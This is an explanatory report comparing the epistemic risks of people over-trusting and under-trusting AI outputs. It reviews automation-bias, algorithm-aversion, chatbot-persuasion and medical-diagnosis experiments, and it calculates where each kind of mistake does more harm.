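# Over-trust and under-trust of AI outputs: which is the greater epistemic risk?

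## How to compare trusting AI too much with trusting it too little

People who get answers from artificial intelligence (AI) can accept a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject a correct one, called under-reliance. Both are epistemic risks, meaning risks to what a person knows, because over-reliance leaves someone with a false belief and under-reliance leaves them without a true one. Over time, people may also lose some of their ability to tell true from false.

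Researchers disagree about whether over-trust or under-trust deserves more worry. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that over-reliance must become a central concern for anyone building or studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, start from the opposite worry that doctors and patients who do not trust an AI's recommendations are unlikely to follow them, even when the treatment would help the patient.

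People can trust AI too much in some settings and too little in others. Which mistake is worse depends on four quantities: how often the AI is wrong, how often people accept its wrong answers, how often they reject its right ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The distinction between trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little predates chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified the ways people go wrong with automation, and two of their terms, misuse and disuse, are still used. Misuse is over-reliance on a machine, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted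 off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See's remedy was to match trust to a system's capability, which they called calibration. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They separately defined resolution as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone whose trust barely changes between a very good system and a poor one has low resolution, even if that trust is about right on average.

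Trust here means an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

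It is much easier to ask people whether they trust AI than to observe whether they rely on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that compared people's reliance on AI advice with whether the advice was correct. They argue that trust scores do not measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. A survey showing that the public distrusts chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people reject chatbots' correct answers.

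### Can anyone trust an AI, or only rely on it?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. On a view that goes back to Annette Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will, which is why a friend can betray you but a shelf cannot. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this view to medicine. On this account, a diagnostic system has no good will towards the patient, so the patient can rely on it but cannot trust it as they would a doctor. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes an ongoing debate over whether trust is anything more than reliance.

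Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, goes further and denies that generative AI deserves even the trust people place in a car or a parachute. He grants that it is reliable, in the sense that its answers are probably accurate, but argues that it lacks safety. An outcome is safe when it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but does not know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Pritchard compares trusting generative AI to relying on the odds. It usually produces accurate answers, but it also fabricates facts and sources, which to him shows an indifference to truth that could easily have made the accurate answers wrong too. On his view, people cannot gain knowledge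 by simply trusting generative AI, but they can by using it and checking the result.

The lottery case supports this argument better than Pritchard's parachute case. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump, and says that nobody should trust it. He is right, but a one percent chance of death is reason enough to reject the parachute, whatever the mechanism, without appealing to safety.

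Simion and Kelp argue that accounts built on good will are too human-centred, since people sensibly call one self-driving car trustworthy and another not without considering the car's motives. On their account, trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact gets obligations from its function, much as a heart ought to pump blood. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a similar view: an AI that reliably behaves truthfully and is honest about the limits of its knowledge functions as a trustworthy informant, whatever its internal states. A critic could reply that people should just rely on good AI, and that trust is unnecessary. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer that people may be unwilling to rely on what they do not trust, and that where AI diagnoses certain cancers better than doctors,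 this unwillingness harms patients. They do not test this empirical claim, though Lee and See's review of automation supports a general link between trust and reliance.

This dispute matters little for counting mistakes, because both camps accept that people rely on AI, and reliance is enough to count them. It does affect how serious the mistakes are. If Pritchard is right, a person who accepts a right answer unchecked gains a true belief but no knowledge, so a person who rejects it loses less than it seems. Telling people that AI is the wrong sort of thing to trust may itself produce under-reliance if Kelp and Simion are right.

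### The two losses

Two formulas put the mistakes on one scale:

Loss from over-reliance = AI error rate × share of wrong answers people accept × cost of accepting a wrong answer

Loss from under-reliance = AI accuracy × share of right answers people reject × cost of rejecting a right answer

In each line, the first two terms multiply to give the frequency of the mistake among all answers, and multiplying by the harm per mistake gives the total harm. The two shares have different denominators, which causes most of the confusion. If wrong answers are rare, people can accept nearly all of them and still do little harm that way.

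The formulas treat every answer as right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's output may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. The formulas also assess answers one at a time, while some harm builds up across many. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues warn that doctors may lose diagnostic skill through long dependence on AI. Anyone who takes that seriously has to include it in the harm from over-reliance, and will probably have to guess how large it is.

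### A worked example: used-car prices

An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, supplies three of the four quantities. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications, an asking price and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and judged whether each car was reasonably priced or overpriced. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers without seeing the advice. The researchers chose listings to make the advice right exactly 75 percent of the time, so this figure doesn't measure the model's skill.

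Each trial had only two possible answers, so participants were wrong whenever they overrode right advice and right whenever they overrode wrong advice. They overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. The advice was wrong in 25 percent of trials, so they accepted wrong advice in 15.3 percent.

Which mistake was worse depends on whether we compare rates or counts. People accepted wrong advice 61 percent of the time (15.3 out of 25) and rejected right advice 28 percent of the time (20.8 out of 75). Over-reliance was therefore more than twice as common per opportunity, but under-reliance caused more errors in total because right advice came up three times as often. The loss formulas use counts. People who accepted every piece of advice without reading it would have scored 75 percent, while the participants averaged between 62 and 67 percent, depending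 on what the screen showed them.

Mishra and colleagues did not calculate the AI accuracy at which the risks of over-trust and under-trust are equal. The table shows a new calculation based on their percentages. It assumes that the 61 and 28 percent rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes.

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | Right answers rejected, per 1,000 | Cost ratio at which the losses are equal |
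|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 306 | 139 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 153 | 208 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 61 | 250 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 31 | 263 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 6 | 275 | 45 |

The last column shows how many times more harmful accepting a wrong answer must be than rejecting a right one for over-reliance to do as much harm overall as under-reliance. If the two errors are equally harmful, over-reliance does more harm overall when the AI's accuracy is below about 69 percent, and under-reliance does more above that threshold. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 96 percent.

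Two features of the experiment affect these numbers. Participants had only two choices, so rejecting a right answer meant giving a wrong one. This makes rejection look more harmful than it may be outside the laboratory, where someone who rejects a right answer may look the matter up and lose only a few minutes. Participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing the advice, so the 61 percent includes people who would have misjudged the car anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues criticize accept-or-reject measures in general because they cannot separate relying on an AI from happening to agree with it.

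Counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed gives a different result. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of such cases, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. By this count, under-reliance is worse per opportunity as well, with people wrongly rejecting the AI's answer 66 percent of the time and wrongly accepting it 20 percent of the time. But this method leaves out every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, and some of those people might have caught the error if the AI had not confirmed it.

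### Why the rates may not stay fixed

In the table, cases of under-reliance increase as AI improves, but that assumes people keep accepting and rejecting its outputs at the same rates, and they probably won't. Parasuraman and Riley listed the reliability of automation among the things that affect how people monitor it. Berger and colleagues warn that people may default to the AI's suggestions when they know it is better than they are and time is short. Mishra and colleagues gave participants no feedback, and note that reliance changes as people see how accurate a system is. Automation bias, the tendency to let an aid replace one's own checking, would raise acceptance, while algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, would keep it lower.

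There is a simple way to see what such shifts do. The share of answers people accept consists of right answers accepted plus wrong answers accepted. The AI's accuracy consists of right answers accepted plus right answers rejected. Subtract one from the other and the right answers accepted cancel out:

Acceptance rate − AI accuracy = wrong answers accepted − right answers rejected

Over-reliance is more common than under-reliance exactly when people accept the AI's answers more often than the AI is right. The car buyers accepted 69.5 percent of advice that was 75 percent accurate, so they rejected right advice 5.5 points more often than they accepted wrong advice (20.8 percent of cases against 15.3). Now suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time and its users accept 99 percent of its answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, they accept about 50 wrong ones and reject about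 10 right ones, compared with 31 and 263 in the table. Total mistakes fall by about four-fifths, and most of the remaining ones come from over-reliance.

### Accepting more is different from discriminating better

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To get closer to it, people need discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, which is close to what Lee and See called resolution. Discrimination differs from how much output people accept overall. Accepting more output reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, while better discrimination can reduce both.

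The car experiment shows how easily more agreement with an AI can be mistaken for better judgement. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each. Those who saw the fuller display made the correct decision more often (66.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.8), but mostly they just agreed with the AI more. They followed more of its right advice (77.4 percent, compared with 67.8) and caught fewer of its errors (35.4 percent, compared with 43.8). When the two partial verdicts matched, people took the match as confirmation, although the researchers had designed the experiment so that a match carried no information about whether the advice was right.

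Per 1,000 decisions, the fuller display prevented 72 rejections of right advice and added 20 acceptances of wrong advice. Although it raised accuracy, it did net harm if accepting wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how much they lean towards or against advice in general. Following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. They compared ordinary AI advice with a scheme in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks ties. The scheme did better in all ten datasets, but for different reasons. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87 percent accurate and unaided people 51 percent, so people who received advice could have matched the scheme just by following more of it. On judging whether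 book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88 percent and the AI 84. Their leaning was already close to neutral, so they could have matched the scheme only by getting much better at telling right advice from wrong.

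## How often people make each mistake in experiments

The loss formulas include two quantities that have to come from experiments, the share of wrong answers people accept and the share of right answers they reject. Researchers have been measuring both since the 1990s, and their results vary widely. Much of the variation seems to depend on whether people have already given their own answer and whether they have seen the machine make mistakes.

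### Early experiments with aids and algorithms

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half monitored the gauges unaided, while the other half also had a computer that flagged events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

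Missing an event that the system didn't flag is an error of omission, and following an incorrect prompt from the system is an error of commission. The later experiments described here measure only errors of commission, so they leave out cases where people assume nothing is wrong because an AI flagged nothing.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found people under-trusting a statistical model. Participants used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's. In the first study, about two-thirds of the people who had never seen the model's results chose the model, but only about a quarter of those who had watched it make forecasts did. Even people who had seen the model beat them tended to avoid it. Choosing their own predictions was costly, because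 these had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the MBA studies.

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore published *Algorithm Appreciation*, whose title suggests the opposite. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), people's reliance on the advice was 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

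The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm was, and most of Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results chose it too. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm with other people, while Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had participants choose between a model and themselves. When Logg and colleagues offered people a choice between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little, since a weight of 0.45 means they gave more than half the weight to their original guess.

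*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. For example, they are happier to have AI detect fraud than conduct therapy. Much of this evidence is about which source people prefer, though, and someone who prefers a human doctor can still follow the software's advice.

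### Chatbots that give wrong answers by design

Chatbots differ from these older aids because they explain their answers fluently and people often consult them before forming a view. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people to see what happens when a chatbot is wrong. Participants worked on seven puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong, and could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time, at random, and the obvious wrong answer otherwise, with a short explanation either way.

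In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale.

As with the car buyers, many of these people would have been wrong anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Right answers raised the share solved by about 25 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by about 14. On average, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51 percent, slightly more than people without one.

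The follow rates also leave out much of the under-reliance. On puzzles where the chatbot had the right answer, people asked for it and then overrode it only 4 percent of the time, but 46 percent of the time they never asked. They got 29 percent of these puzzles wrong, and at least 25 of those 29 percentage points came from people who hadn't asked. Not asking was reasonable with this chatbot, but with a better one it would lead to many avoidable mistakes.

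In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants followed 57.7 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0 percent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 percent, compared with 87.6 percent). Both mistakes were therefore less common in this group, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

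The table shows these rates beside the two sets from the previous section. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the AI accuracy above which rejecting right answers becomes a more common mistake than accepting wrong ones.

| Experiment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy at which the mistakes are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | 61% | 28% | 69% |
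| Disagreements between person and AI (Berger and colleagues) | 20% | 66% | 23% |
| Puzzles, first experiment (Shaw and Nave) | 80% | 7% | 92% |
| Puzzles with pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 58% | 8% | 88% |

Berger and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Their participants had an answer of their own to defend. Those who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot had chosen to ask for help, and many probably had no firm answer yet. The rows therefore describe people in different positions, so averaging them would be a mistake.

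*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also measured both mistakes. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants first identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The paper reports that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of the easier trials and rejected right advice in 45.1 percent.

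Both percentages are shares of all the trials, with right and wrong advice pooled. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance that a member of the public would switch to it was 18.2 percent, close to Berger and colleagues' figure. The 45.1 percent is probably inflated, because it seems to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had endorsed. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total is 1,592 trials. With 702 people, five easy trials each and AI advice in 45 percent of them, we would expect about 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed.

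### When people can say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments force people to answer, but outside the laboratory people can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that allowed this response. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these wrong almost every time.

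When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 percent for people with access to it. Some people with access must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The number of people who admitted ignorance changed more. In the third numbered study, participants without AI or stakes declined to answer 32 percent of the questions, got 28 percent right and got 40 percent wrong. Participants with AI declined 2 percent, got 11 percent right and got 87 percent wrong. Much of the harm came from replacing "I don't know" with a false answer. People did this even when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

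Small financial stakes helped a little. When participants in the same study gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice less often. They declined to answer 8 percent of the questions and got 16 percent right, but still got about three-quarters wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues and Shaw and Nave both planted wrong answers, so their experiments measured how susceptible people are when a chatbot errs, not how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. How often people over-rely on AI also depends on how often it is wrong about the questions they actually ask. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered their film questions correctly, although all the newer models they tried failed on the hardest. Shaw makes a similar point in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive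 surrender, study finds*, saying the puzzles are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

People may also become more susceptible to automation bias as an aid's errors become rarer. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### Learning which AI to believe

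A high initial acceptance rate would matter less if people could learn from experience which assistants to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much it still influenced participants.

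When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, four conversations did not help participants judge which chatbot to believe. The one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right.

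Reliance generally started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, roughly as in Dietvorst's experiments. Jones and colleagues' participants were right to abandon a chatbot that was always wrong, but Dietvorst's gave up on a model that still outperformed them. Seeing a machine's errors helps only if people compare them with their own. It is also very easy to tell a perfect record from a completely bad one, and in most real choices between a person and an AI, the difference in accuracy is smaller.

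In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot persuaded many participants to change answers they had already given. Conversation may explain why, since a chatbot that argued its case in the third experiment persuaded people substantially more than its answer alone did. In the fourth experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers.

### Stated distrust is a poor guide to reliance

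In November 2026, City St George's, University of London, reported investment experiments with more than 1,250 people in which AI advice influenced AI sceptics too (pressetext, *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*). Musso and Kappes (2023), also at City, had asked participants whether they preferred an AI or a human adviser, then gave them advice from one or the other over 26 or 32 rounds of a paid investment game and measured how much they used it. This design measures trust separately from reliance, but being influenced by advice is a mistake only when the advice is bad.

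*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested the effect of bad advice. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. Telling people that the chatbot was provided by a bank with an interest in the sale gave them a strong reason to distrust it, but did not weaken its influence.

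Attitudes toward AI sometimes predict behaviour. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often, and their odds of following a wrong answer more than tripled with each standard deviation increase in trust. But Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in average trust between the cadets and the public (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), even though the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets' greater skill at the task, which showed in practice rounds, may have helped, although practice scores did not predict these errors in the statistical analysis.

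International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* (2026) reports a poll by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. Fifty-six percent trusted AI tools, and two-thirds regularly used AI for help with investing. Eighty-six percent understood that they needed to check the sources AI refers to, yet 38 percent were happy to make an investment decision based solely on its output. If those figures cover the same respondents, at least 24 percent were in both groups.

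General opinion about AI is even less informative. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises Pew Research Center surveys in which more US adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively, while half used a chatbot. A person can expect AI to be bad for society and still believe a chatbot's answer about tax deadlines.

### People and AI working together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Where the AI was better than people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than they did alone.

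This is some of the best evidence that under-reliance is common. When people see an AI's answer and can keep or change it, they can score below the AI only by changing more right answers than wrong ones. People who scored below an AI that was more accurate than they were alone were therefore, on balance, overriding it too often. The argument applies less clearly to open-ended work such as writing, where people and AI together did better than they did on decisions. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested classifiers and other older systems, which people may find easier to override than a chatbot that can give counterarguments.

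Berger, Analytis and two colleagues reanalysed these experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) and found that in most of them, participants were never told whether their decisions were right. Human-AI combinations did relatively better in the experiments that included this feedback, and tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone when participants also received explanations. Results were worse in experiments that provided explanations without feedback. The experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that feedback caused the improvement. But Jones and colleagues assigned feedback experimentally and found that it made a large difference.

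Rejecting good advice now sacrifices more accuracy than it did when most of these experiments took place, because the advice has improved. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. Someone who drops one of these bots after seeing it miss a few forecasts, as Dietvorst's participants did with their model, would need to forecast about as well as a professional to avoid losing accuracy.

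## What each mistake costs in medicine, law and other work

In most of the experiments above, a wrong answer cost participants nothing or a few cents. At work, any harm usually falls on someone else, such as a patient or a client. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given practising doctors AI advice and graded their diagnoses against known answers.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

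In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

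The doctors may never have received good advice from GPT-4, so their results don't show that they ignored it. The researchers carefully wrote the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the doctors wrote their own, and more than half of them used such chatbots less than once a month. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial did not measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 designed to work with doctors. Doctors who used it in two workflows scored 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for doctors with conventional references and 90 percent for the AI alone. Better delivery of the advice closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between doctors with conventional references and the AI alone.

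A newer trial with GPT-5 gives a clearer answer because the researchers showed doctors the AI's suggestions directly. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, to list up to three diagnoses for complex kidney cases. Then 53 of them saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their lists. Their final lists contained the right diagnosis 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for doctors without AI and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone.

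When a doctor started out wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the mistake in 85 of 178 cases and did not in the other 93. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. Over-reliance would have done as much harm as under-reliance in this trial only if that one new error was 93 times as harmful as a missed correction. One case is very weak evidence, though. At the top of the trial's confidence interval, there would be about five new errors, and the ratio would be about 17. The 69 also seem to include correct answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so doctors were probably easier to mislead than the one-in-69 rate implies.

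In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions, and compared the readings with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The algorithm was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Open distrust doesn't explain this, because only 16 percent of participants who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate, and the radiologists did move their estimates towards its predictions.

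In the model that best fits the data, radiologists make two errors at once. They give the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treat the prediction as independent evidence, although both readings come from the same X-ray. If a shadow looks slightly suspicious to the radiologist and also raises the AI's predicted probability of disease, the radiologist counts some of the same evidence twice.

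Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone cannot make AI advice harmful, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still gains a little from it. Double-counting can do harm. The radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions, though confident predictions that a patient was healthy helped them. They were therefore under-relying on the AI in general and doing something close to over-relying on its uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do better to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

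### Doctors who follow bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested over-reliance in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three cases with errors, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each.

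That gap probably overstates the harm of bad advice, because the planted-error trial had no group without AI. A doctor who got a wrong recommendation also missed out on a right one, and right ones can help a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial by the same research group with 60 trained doctors, those with a chatbot scored 71.4 percent and those without one scored 42.6 percent. Sánchez notes that the planted-error trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

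Two other experiments do include people working alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that, when the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63 percent of the time alone and 53 percent with the AI. When the AI withheld its less certain predictions, accuracy recovered to 62 percent, but clinicians missed more real diagnoses.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 74.6 percent of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3 percent without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. Doctors who never saw it gave that diagnosis 38.8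 percent of the time, so most of the matches that look like over-reliance would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

The largest effects come from a mammogram-reading experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers were right only 46 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than real systems have.

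AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study, also covered by Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers found 71 percent of certain cancers unaided, but 39 percent when they used an AI that had failed to flag those cancers. Skitka and colleagues' students made the same kind of omission error when they missed events in a simulated cockpit.

### Which mistake costs patients more?

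*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six studies of more than 300 medical professionals, who recorded a diagnosis before seeing advice from a simulated AI. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own about twice as often as they switched. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own between four and six times as often as they switched (the paper reports two slightly different estimates). These figures are close to Berger and colleagues' results across ten datasets. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is more common and more serious than over-reliance, and that the field has focused too much on over-reliance.

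All six studies made doctors commit to an answer first, which probably encourages them to defend it. But under-reliance can do more damage than over-reliance even when doctors accept most of the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians initially disagreed with an AI about 499 ear images and switched to its answer in 395 of them. They were wrong in 16 of the cases where they switched and in 71 of the 104 where they rejected its answer. The AI was probably right in many of those 71, though both may have been wrong in some.

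Evidence from real hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked how 389 radiologists read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI in 97 percent of cases where it reported no clot, but in only 84 percent of cases where it reported one. In the first year, they rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported. A rejection is a mistake only if the clot was real, so the rejection rate alone does not measure under-reliance. Rejections later became less common, which could reflect either learning or automation bias, according to the paper.

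None of these studies measured how much harm patients suffered. In diagnosis, the two mistakes often have the same consequence. A radiologist can miss the same cancer by dismissing a correct warning or by believing a false all-clear. So there is no general reason to treat accepting a wrong answer as 17 or 93 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, and in settings like the kidney trial, under-reliance probably does more harm. There is more reason to worry about over-reliance in image reading, especially when the AI is wrong about something the doctor would have caught.

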